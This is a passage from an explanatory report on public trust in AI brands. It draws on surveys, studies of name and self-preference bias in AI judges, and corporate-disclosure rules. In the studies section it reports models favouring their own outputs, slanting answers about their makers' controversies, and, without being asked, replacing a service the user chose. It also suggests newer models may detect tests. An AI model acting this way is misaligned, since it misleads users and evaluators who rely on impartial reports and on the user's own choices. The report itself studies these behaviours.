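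Meta's reputation probably affects how people see Meta AI. It was the only brand in Laughlin's report on which most people who don't use AI had an opinion. They could not have formed that opinion by using the assistant, and Laughlin attributes it to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, based on a survey of 302 US adults, found that people felt less warmly towards Meta AI than towards the other leading brands, and attributes this to the company's history of data controversies.

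In Japan the effect may run in the other direction. Google Search is the most trusted brand that Morning Consult tracks there, and Laughlin argues that this gives Gemini an advantage. Gemini has caught up with ChatGPT on trust in Japan, which is consistent with trust in Google carrying over to Gemini. But both assistants gained 15.5 percentage points in users over the year, so it is not clear that Google's name brought Gemini more new users.

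People in some countries trust AI companies less than technology companies in general. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reports that technology and computer firms rank near the top of all industries for reputation in the UK and the US, while AI companies rank much lower. AI companies rank relatively high in China and Kenya.

When asked what would make them trust AI tools more, 44% of the 302 Americans chose safety guardrails and 40% chose better accuracy. Only 13% chose endorsement by a brand they trust, the least popular option. This is weak evidence that names don't matter, because people can be wrong about what influences them. The students who watched Nisbett and Wilson's lecturer were sure, incorrectly, that their general impression of him had not affected their other ratings.

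### Whether use builds trust

Zou (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). People who used a particular assistant trusted it more than people who only knew its name, as we would expect if experience mattered more than reputation. Zou works at Profound, a company that sells businesses tools for tracking how AI assistants present them.

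Respondents ranked the assistants they trusted most. Among people who knew of each assistant but did not use it, 60% put Gemini in their top three, 54% ChatGPT and 41% Anthropic's Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three. Zou calls the 35-point gap between Claude's users and non-users an "experiential lift" and concludes in the paper's abstract that trust is "earned through use rather than reputation".

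However, people tend to choose an assistant they already like. Suppose 100 people have heard of a product and 50 of them favour it. Of those 50, 30 start using it, as do 10 of the others, and nobody changes their mind afterwards.

| | Favour the product | Don't favour it | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Non-users | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The gap is 42 points, wider than Claude's, although using the product had no effect on anyone's opinion. It would widen further if unconvinced users quit. If 5 of the 10 did, 30 of the remaining 35 users would favour the product, or 86%. Zou counts people as users only if they used an assistant in the past month, so some of Claude's non-users may have tried it and disliked it.

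Zou acknowledges in the conclusion that the survey can't show whether use raises trust or trusting people adopt the product, and describes trust as both earned through use and inherited from reputation. This fits the evidence better than the abstract does. ChatGPT's figure also rises by 24 points among its users, to 78%, so they rank it in their top three about as often as Claude's users rank Claude. The two products' ratings differ mainly among non-users, and Claude is less well known.

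Non-users of ChatGPT and Claude also differ. Everyone in the survey uses some AI assistant and nearly everyone has heard of ChatGPT, so the 13% who know it but don't use it have mostly chosen another assistant over the market leader. The 45% who know Claude but don't use it may never have had a reason to try it.

Zou's other main result is that Claude beats every rival head-to-head. Among people who ranked both products in a pair, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% placed it above Gemini. The abstract describes these people as users of both products, which doesn't quite fit the numbers. Since 86% of the sample used ChatGPT and 77% used Gemini, at least 63%, or about 1,260 people, used both of those products, but only 1,081 ranked both. If people ranked only their three favourites, anyone who left Claude out would be excluded from its comparisons instead of counting against it.

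For example, suppose 60 of 100 people rank ChatGPT but not Claude, while 40 rank both and 24 of those put Claude higher. Claude would win 60% to 40% among people who ranked both, even though 76 of the 100 prefer ChatGPT.

Other surveys show similar gaps between users and everyone else, and the cause is just as uncertain. YouGov found that Claude had the highest US customer satisfaction score (62.5, against 56.0 for Gemini and 55.0 for ChatGPT), but the lowest accuracy score of the three among people who had only heard of it (10.0, against 17.6 and 15.6). The Oxford Internet Institute reports that 56% of British people who have never used AI see it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who use it weekly.

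Changes over time give a rough test of whether chatbot use itself raises trust. According to The Next Web (2026), 49% of US adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. If becoming a user raised a person's trust by 35 points, this 16-point increase in use would raise average trust by 5 or 6 points. Pew's figure for little or no confidence in AI companies did not change. Bad news could have cancelled out a gain, and confidence in companies generally is not the same as ranking one assistant above another. Still, the unchanged figure makes it less likely that use greatly raises trust in the companies.

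A better test would give randomly chosen non-users a free subscription and compare them some months later with people who had not received one.

### Using products from companies one distrusts

Americans' use of AI and their distrust of it have both grown. Laughlin found that the share who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who don't trust AI "at all" rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. In the smaller Morning Consult survey, 67% found AI tools helpful and empowering, and 53% leaned towards the view that the tools exploit their data.

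Much of the distrust has little to do with whether an answer is right. The most common complaints in Laughlin's survey were that people have used AI products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). In Navigator Research's poll of contested districts, 65% agreed that AI chief executives are part of "a corrupt elite". People who agree with that could still trust a chatbot's answer to an everyday question, such as how to cook a dish. The statement was also strongly worded and came from a progressive polling group that tests political messages, so the result probably overstates the hostility.

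Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, describes a poll for CNBC of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. When asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, 69% said they did not trust Sam Altman, whose company makes the most widely used chatbot. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives, at 35%.

People can also distrust a company's conduct and still decide that its product is worth using. Zou asked users to choose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company treated their conversations. The choices imply that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep the company from training on their data. In Zou's model these amounts add up, so a plan with all three practices is worth about $21 a month less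 to the average user than a plan with none. Someone who would value the plan without these practices at $30 a month would still gain from using the plan with all three if it were free.

These amounts come from hypothetical choices, and people's behaviour suggests that their preferences are weaker, or that they know less, than the amounts imply. More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on what they type. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing was more closely associated with using the tools than a one-point rise in concern on a five-point scale.

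Whether people rely on AI also depends on their alternatives. Navigator Research's focus groups included uninsured people who used AI to save on healthcare. Someone whose only other choice is an expensive appointment or no advice may rely on a chatbot she wouldn't trust if she could afford a doctor. Others may think they can manage the risk themselves. Laughlin's respondents gave themselves a net score of +16 for using AI responsibly, 30 points higher than the score they gave AI companies.

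A poll that finds low trust in AI companies doesn't measure how many people would take ibuprofen because a chatbot suggested it. Pew found that 20% of the chatbot users it surveyed use chatbots for medical advice.

### Trust in a company's country

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) compared trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT among 405 people in mainland China. All had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one. Each person rated both assistants from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (emotional closeness and goodwill).

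DeepSeek scored slightly higher for cognitive trust, at 3.58 against 3.50 (d = 0.13), and had a larger lead in affective trust, at 3.44 against 3.18 (d = 0.38). Both leads depended on how much people trusted the government, including its handling of AI.

| Trust in government | DeepSeek's lead in cognitive trust | DeepSeek's lead in affective trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.19 | 0.43 |

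People who rate everything highly often create false correlations in surveys. They are less of a problem here, because they would rate both assistants highly and the difference between the two would stay the same. The pattern also resembles the result of Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which Americans doubted a model's sincerity but not its competence when it was labeled Chinese. In both countries, an assistant's nationality affected whether people thought it meant well more than whether they thought it was competent.

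Huang and colleagues argue that people who trust their government extend that trust to a domestic assistant operating under its rules. The survey can't separate this from patriotism, which probably goes with trust in government. It also can't separate the effect of the name from that of the product. DeepSeek may simply write more natural Chinese, and Chinese users generally need a VPN or an unofficial service to reach ChatGPT. One item in the affective scale is whether people are willing to share their feelings and work with the assistant, and someone using a restricted foreign service has practical reasons not to. Many of the participants were students, and the researchers collected the answers between February and April 2025, just after DeepSeek had become famous worldwide, so its lead may be different now.

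Outside China, people's views of a country also affect their views of its AI. Pew Research Center found that 57% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, excluding China. Clear majorities in 11 of those countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but people trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net trust scores of +22 for Japanese models, +16 for American models and −8 for Chinese models.

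Japan ranked first for trust, although none of the leading chatbots in these polls is Japanese. Few respondents can have based their view of Japanese models on using them, so they must have judged mostly by their opinion of Japan or its other products. Stated trust also had limited effect on what respondents used. Most people who said they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

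Trust in the same product varies widely between countries. In Laughlin's figures for 28 countries, ChatGPT's net trust ranges from 80 in Nigeria to 3 in Canada, with India at 73 and the United States at 18. People in different countries use rating scales differently, and some surveys may mainly reach well-educated people in cities. ChatGPT may also be more useful where doctors and tutors are scarce. But it is unlikely to be more accurate in Nigeria than in Canada, so accuracy can't explain most of the gap.

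### Whether a name predicts accuracy

A reader who can't check an answer has good reason to start from the provider's record, as the Bayesian example of providers A and B showed. This helps only if providers differ in how often their answers are right, and if people know roughly how they differ.

How often an AI model misleads people depends partly on whether it guesses or responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Two equally knowledgeable models can therefore mislead people at very different rates, even if the same company makes both.

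Suppose a company offers a bold model and a cautious one, and each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The bold model guesses on half of the other 40 and the cautious one on a tenth of them, and every guess is wrong. The bold model gives 20 wrong answers and the cautious model gives 4.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 50% | 25% |
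| Cautious model | 10% | 6% |

Someone who judges accuracy by the company's name would expect both models to be equally accurate, although the bold model's answers are wrong four times as often. The cautious model's drawback is that it leaves 36 questions unanswered, compared with 20 for the bold model.

A company's name helps people choose between companies only if its models behave similarly to each other and differ from its rivals' models. To check this, researchers would have to test several models from each company on the kinds of questions people actually ask.

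British users see only small differences in accuracy between the leading AI tools. In *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), YouGov asked British AI users which tools give accurate or inaccurate information. ChatGPT had a net score of 7.3, Gemini 5.6, Copilot 3.6 and Claude 1.9. These gaps partly reflect how well known each tool is, because people who haven't heard of a tool can't call it accurate. Only 37% of these users knew Claude, while 93% knew ChatGPT. Among those who knew each tool, Claude's score rises to 5.2 and ChatGPT's to about 7.9, which halves the gap.

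These scores also depend on who is surveyed. ChatGPT scored +7.3 for accuracy among British AI users, but −4.5 in YouGov's figures for all British consumers who had heard of it. Selection could again explain the difference, since people who think chatbots are inaccurate have less reason to use them.

The scores measure opinion, so they can't show whether the tools people consider more accurate really are. A company's reputation can also mislead because it builds up over years, while the company can replace the model behind its name in a few weeks. The new model may guess much more or much less than the old one.

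### Reputations that changed when the model did not

A company's reputation can change for reasons other than product quality, and the clearest sign is a growing gap in opinion between two groups who can use the same product. Axios (2026) reports its annual poll with Harris on the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 it was 12 points higher. OpenAI improved its models greatly in those two years, but it offered the same ones to both parties, so answer quality can't easily explain why their opinions diverged. The change of president in 2025 and Donald Trump's support for the industry are more likely reasons.

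Laughlin's monthly figures show a similar split in average net trust across ten AI brands. Among Democrats, it fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Laughlin notes that overall trust in the industry began to fall amid bad news about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on privacy and mental health. Some of that news concerned how chatbots behave, so it could reasonably have changed people's view of the products. But it doesn't explain why trust fell only among Democrats, unless they heard more of the news or cared more about it.

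Early in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute gave the public some evidence of the company's principles, but none of how often Claude is right. In May, Anthropic ranked 15th in the Axios Harris poll and OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point.

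Axios gives no score from before the dispute, so it is unclear whether the dispute caused Anthropic's high ranking. One might also expect a quarrel with a Republican president to divide the parties more. John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, says the other AI firms' reputations have all shifted to the right, so the dispute may have kept Anthropic's from doing the same. Laughlin found that Anthropic's net trust rose by only 1.4 points in the year to April, and most Americans still had no opinion of it.

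Advertising can also change a reputation without changing the product. YouGov found that the share of British AI users who prefer Gemini rose from 7.0% in March 2026 to 11.4% in July, while Google was running several advertising campaigns. YouGov does not claim that the campaigns caused the rise. Its March sample may have been as small as about 100 people, so chance alone could produce a difference this large. Google also updates Gemini often, which could also have contributed.

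None of these polls tracked how people judged actual answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a partisan warning made ChatGPT about a quarter less persuasive, which suggests that a company's political image could affect those judgements. To test this outside an experiment, researchers would have to show the same saved answers, some right and some wrong, to similar groups of people before and after an event like Anthropic's dispute.

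## Name effects when AI models judge or recommend

AI models now make many choices before a person reads anything. Developers use them to grade other models' answers, and assistants choose which articles to summarise and which products to suggest. If a model favours a company's name, that preference can affect users who never see the name. For example, a hospital may choose a chatbot partly on its test scores, which AI models often assign. Human checking may not remove the bias. In experiments described in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), people who saw a model's judgement first tended to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong.

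Researchers have also put the names of different real AI systems on the same text and shown it to AI judges. Nobody seems to have done this with human readers.

### Swapping names on blog posts

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* used ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 as both writers and judges. Each model wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, then voted for the best post under each title and rated all 30 posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts with no author names, with the true names and with two arrangements of false names.

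The table shows how often each judge voted for its own post. A judge that voted at random would pick its own post a third of the time.

| Judge | No name shown | True name shown | Post labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 11% (its true name) |

When Gemini's posts carried Claude's name instead, Gemini voted for them 51% of the time. Votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points, while ratings moved by at most 12 points. Votes can exaggerate a small effect. If a judge scores one post 8.0 out of 10 and another 7.9, a name that adds 0.2 points to the second post changes the winner but hardly changes the scores.

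In one arrangement of false names, Gemini chose posts labelled "Claude", and Claude chose posts labelled "ChatGPT" 54% of the time. The paper gives these as examples of judges favouring posts they believed to be their own, but a reputation that the judges shared, good for Claude and bad for Gemini, fits these results better. The study had only ten titles and gives no margins of error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

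### Ranking medical answers with names hidden and shown

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked the eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers calculated self-preference for each answer as follows:

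*self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model*

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average, so it is 2 if the model places its answer third and the others place it fifth. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model that writes well does not look biased just for ranking itself highly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its self-preference was only 0.97.

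All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the strongest self-preference, at 2.94 positions. The smaller Qwen model showed the weakest, at 0.32, although its answers ranked last overall.

For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the true names of the models that wrote them showing. Self-preference was 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them, so hiding the names would not have reduced the bias here. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The study had no completed ratings from doctors for comparison, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

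### Why the two studies differ

The medical result may not contradict the blog-post result, because the medical result's measure can't detect a reputation that all the judges share. If the name "Claude" led every judge to move Claude's answer up one place, the rank from Claude and the average rank from the others would both improve by one, and the difference between them would stay the same.

The designs also differ in ways that could change the size of a name effect. The medical study used only true names, so each name appeared with its usual style, whereas false names separate name from style. Its judges ranked eight answers, where a small bias usually moves an answer by about one place, while the blog-post judges voted for one winner out of three. Judges can check the facts in medical answers against what they know, but there is no right answer to which blog post is best. The medical judges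 were also about a year newer. Because all of these differences occurred together, we can't tell which mattered most.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested recent models with false names. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four documents out of 10. He had written all four without AI, and changed only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document from Claude". The name typically changed the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Gemini scored documents 0.05 points higher under its own name than under rivals' names, while GPT scored them 0.04 points lower and Claude 0.10 points lower.

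Effects on single documents were larger than the averages. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored part of a book 0.56 points lower. The largest gap between any two names on one document was 0.85 points, which as a share of the scale is not far below the 12 points out of 100 in the blog-post ratings. Newer models may therefore be almost as sensitive to names as older ones, and much of the difference between the studies may come from counting votes.

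Popov had to put the file name into the text of the request. In a small follow-up test, he uploaded the exam answer as a file instead, and the effect of Claude's name on Claude's score changed direction. A company can't assume that a name effect measured in one setting will be the same in its own product.

### Telling a model what is its own

When Claude judges a text labelled "Claude", it may respond to Claude's reputation or to being told that the text is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of reputation by leaving out model names. They told ten AI judges that an item was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", whether or not this was true. Each item was a set of 20 story elements chosen from a shared list of 200, so it contained none of the selecting model's own writing.

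The judges scored the same items 0.43 points higher out of 7 when the items were labelled as the judges' own. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores, so it did not simply make judges more generous.

When the selections were unlabelled, Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The medical judges did favour their own unlabelled answers. Those answers were full texts with a style and a line of reasoning, while a selection from a shared list contains little that a judge could recognise. Judges therefore seem to have two separate biases, one towards familiar writing and one towards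 anything described as their own.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) varied what they told GPT-4o about its identity and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" beside each word in a list of good and bad words. When told nothing about its identity, it gave answers favourable to GPT 53% of the time, about chance level. This rose to 94% when it was told it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when it was told it was Gemini.

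The assigned identity also affected advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of a proposed medical chatbot out of 7, with the following results.

| What GPT-4o was told | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT" | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| "You are Gemini" | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such tests, which also covered job candidates and security software. Most differences were small. Asking the models to be neutral had little effect.

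The models showed the word preference even when they were assigned the name "Kingo", an invented model with no reputation. Companies routinely tell an assistant its name in hidden instructions, so the name, which is part of its persona, can also affect which products it favours. The models tested are now old, and Popov's mixed results for models' own names suggest that newer ones may behave less consistently.

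### Naming a model or a nationality as the author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested a wider range of labels. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political and social topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to an unspecified AI model, one of the four models, a person of unspecified nationality, or a person from France, China or the United States.

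Average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer when no author was given. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with a statement when told that they had written it, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found for quality scores. A model may judge a political statement more strictly when the statement is presented as its own.

The largest effects came from nationality. All four models agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, about 6 points out of 100. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24 points. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so its score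 no longer depended only on the argument.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a Chinese label had no such clear effect on the Americans, but they debated surveillance and social media, not Taiwan.

### Choosing sources

An assistant that searches the web has to choose which sources to use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same content but named different sources. It also tested the names of online shops. Several models strongly and consistently preferred certain sources, and larger models tended to have stronger preferences.

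The preferences usually depended on the subject. When models chose between papers for a seminar, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but 19% if they were about computer vision.

Whether models recognised a source also depended on how its name was written. One model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle. With real news articles, the source influenced the models' choices more than the content did. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the source had little effect.

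Preferring reputable sources can be sensible when a model can't check a claim. But few people click through from an AI answer, so most will not see the information in a less familiar source.

### Recommending products

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other labs' models named it in 15% of theirs. Parikh reports that labs' models generally favour their own assistant, but gives figures only for Anthropic.

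The gap shows that the answer depends heavily on which company's assistant the user asks, so someone who treats Claude's answer as independent advice gives it too much weight. The gap doesn't show that Claude was a bad recommendation, because the study did not measure which assistant was best.

Google's models recommended Google Search and the Chrome browser less often than other labs' models did, so the models did not favour everything their makers sell. Fame did not guarantee a recommendation either. The models usually named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but usually chose Brooks when asked to recommend some and pick one. The most common answer changed between these two questions in 26 of the 42 categories.

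Parikh traced part of this change to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers is better. The training data contained almost no comparisons of brands. GPT-4o had graded the training answers for one open model, and this stage moved that model's choices about 8 percentage points towards the brands GPT-4o preferred. An AI judge's brand preferences can therefore influence the choices another company's model gives its users.

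*The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing software also favoured particular companies' services and sometimes, without being asked, replaced the service a user had chosen.

A model's answers can also protect a company's reputation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. They compared how favourably each company's models discussed that company's controversies and those of other companies, allowing for differences between stories and between models. A score of 1 would mean completely favourable answers about the model's own maker and completely unfavourable answers about the other companies.

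| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | None detected |

These effects are too small to notice in one conversation, but they all favour the company. At the four companies with a detectable bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could mean the bias is fading, or that newer models are better at detecting tests. The study can't show whether the companies intended the bias.

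### AI judges as stand-ins for human readers

AI judges' answers are a poor guide to how people would respond to company names, though testing AI judges is much cheaper than recruiting the 12,000 people a good experiment might need. In two studies, people and models were given the same texts and labels, and the models' results were the opposite of the people's.

In the fallacy experiment, a human label made people much more accepting of bad reasoning but barely changed the ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nahar and colleagues conclude that this bias is mainly a human one. However, the models separated sound comments from flawed ones less sharply than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments 1.44 points higher than flawed ones, compared with 1.24 points for Gemini and about 0.7 for the other two models.

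Using Queneau's literary exercises, Haverals and Martin found that labels biased AI models more than people. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's passages 30% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% of the time when they were swapped, a difference of 34 points, compared with 14 among people. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that both people and AI judges trusted the same text more when it was labelled as human-written.

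The task may explain the difference, since a model can find a fallacy in the text itself, while a label has more room to influence a judgement about style. There is no fixed way to estimate a name effect in people from one in models. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) also found that models' trust judgements were more extreme and more consistent than people's.

Large numbers of ratings don't solve this problem. Popov's first study collected 10,944 scores from three models, which is more like questioning three people thousands of times than questioning thousands of people. Its narrow margins of error apply only to those models and those four documents.

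Self-preference also has no direct equivalent in human readers, because they are not the model they are judging and did not write its answer. The AI judges also appeared to favor the name "Claude" and mark down "Gemini", which is closer to a brand effect, but respondents to American polls in spring 2026 trusted Gemini more than Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

None of these studies measured whether a person believed an answer because a model had favoured a name. To test that, researchers could have one assistant choose its sources with the names visible and another with the names hidden, then randomly assign each person to read answers from one of the two and record which claims they accept.

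## What an honest assistant and its maker should disclose

A patient who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen sees a name and an answer. She may not know whose model wrote the answer, who chose its reassuring tone or how often the model gets drug interactions wrong. The companies involved know the first two and could measure the third. They could tell her that she is talking to an AI, which company's model it is, that someone designed the persona, and how reliable this particular answer is. Every notice takes some of her attention, so the useful ones are those that give her a good reason to change what she believes.

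### That the source is an AI

People need disclosure most where they could mistake the assistant for a person. Readers in a study by Nahar and colleagues were more lenient towards bad reasoning when they thought a person had written it, and an assistant that passes for human could benefit from the same leniency.

Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that a permanent banner saying so would have almost no effect. The same notice could matter a lot on a phone line, in an email or in a customer service window, where people may not know they are dealing with an AI.

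Anyone who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person should get a true answer, wherever they ask, because the question shows that they aren't sure. A user who asks in character, as part of a story they set up, is not asking sincerely.

### Which company's model it is

Users who know the maker's name can look up independent tests and find out what happens to their conversations. They can also spot a conflict of interest when they ask the assistant which AI subscription to buy.

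Disclosing the underlying model also shows when several opinions come from the same source. Suppose the patient asks three differently branded health chatbots a yes-or-no question, and each chatbot is right 90% of the time. If she starts with no idea of the answer and the chatbots make mistakes independently, the odds that three matching answers are right are 729 to 1. If all three run on the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the second and third answers add no evidence, and the odds remain 9 to 1.

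Companies may withhold the name of the model they use because they don't want competitors to know their supplier, or because attackers who know the model can try tricks that have already worked on it. Knowing the maker can also lead readers to misjudge an answer. For example, a reader who discounted a drug warning because of Sam Altman's political donations would be worse off for knowing that OpenAI made the model.

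Without an experiment on real companies' names, we can only guess the size of the effect. It is probably modest for most names and larger for a company with a reputation for bias on the subject.

A model's exact name is a better guide to accuracy than its maker's name, but it is still incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at two settings, and by mistake at a third, called Extended. People who chose Extended got less thinking under the same name for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

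These details belong on an information page and in the reply to anyone who asks. ChatGPT already tells users which model is active when they ask.

### That someone designed the persona

Some personas include false claims. A chatbot can't have survived breast cancer, and calling one a "nurse" implies a licence that no model holds. A notice that the persona is invented is a poor remedy, because the company could leave the false claim out. California has required this for medical titles since January 2026, when a law, AB 489, barred AI products from using terms that falsely imply a healthcare licence.

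Users may take a warm tone as a sign that the assistant or its maker wishes them well, even though the tone makes no explicit claim. Companies choose that tone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and character the company wants its models to have. The 84-page document describes itself as shaping "who Claude is", according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was making GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, and it lets users adjust the warmth and the number of emojis.

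One objection to telling users that an assistant's manner was designed is that the notice would suggest a different, undesigned assistant underneath. Training shapes all of a model's behaviour, including its accuracy, so a designed manner doesn't necessarily hide a different one. Shop staff are often trained to be friendly too, and customers rarely need a warning about it.

No experiment seems to have tested the effect of telling people only that a company designed a chatbot's character. In the closest experiments, a warning about flattery had little effect, while revealing a campaign chatbot's instructions, including its aim, made it much less persuasive. This suggests that telling users "our designers chose this tone" would change little, and that telling them "this assistant has instructions to recommend our own accounts first" would change more. If a company finds, as Ibrahim and colleagues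 did, that training a model to be warm raises its error rate, disclosing the size of the increase would also help users more than disclosing that somebody chose the tone.

### How reliable this answer is

Of the four facts, only this one helps a user distinguish between answers from the same assistant. It is also the hardest to get right, because a hedge in the wrong place doesn't help.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the assistant should express doubt whenever that would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would be more serious. By default it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong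 answer.

When to hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one ranked above it, which the ranking alone doesn't show. The table gives invented scores for two kinds of question.

| Outcome | Film release date | Drug interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged and right | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −10 | −50 |
| Confident and wrong | −30 | −300 |

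If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a confident answer about the film scores 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) on average and a hedged one scores 8*p* − 10(1 − *p*). The confident answer is better when *p* is above 91%, and no answer is best when *p* is below 56%. For the drug interaction, the same calculation gives thresholds of 99% and 86%. An assistant with a 95% chance of being right should therefore answer confidently about the film but hedge about the drugs.

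All this depends on a good estimate of *p*. Suppose an assistant puts its chance of being right about drug interactions at 99.5% when it is really 90%. It will answer confidently and score −21 on average, when hedging would have scored just above 2. Its maker can detect this error by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with its results on thousands of drug questions, which no user can do. The assistant should disclose its doubt about the answer, and the maker should publish how closely the assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

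### What companies' rules and the law require

Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents describe intended behaviour but don't guarantee it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the *Model Spec* is partly a target for its models.

According to *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". A business that builds a product on Claude may give it another name and personality and tell it not to reveal which model it is. Claude may then decline to share that information, but it should not deny being Claude or imply that it is some other model. Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the business wants it to. It should also convey no more and no less confidence than it has.

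OpenAI's rule against lying is easier to set aside because it is a default that a business can override with an explicit instruction. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI encourages businesses to be open about such changes but doesn't require it. The rule covers false statements and the deliberate withholding of facts that would materially change what the user understands, but the section on lying has no separate rule about denying being an AI. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the document called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

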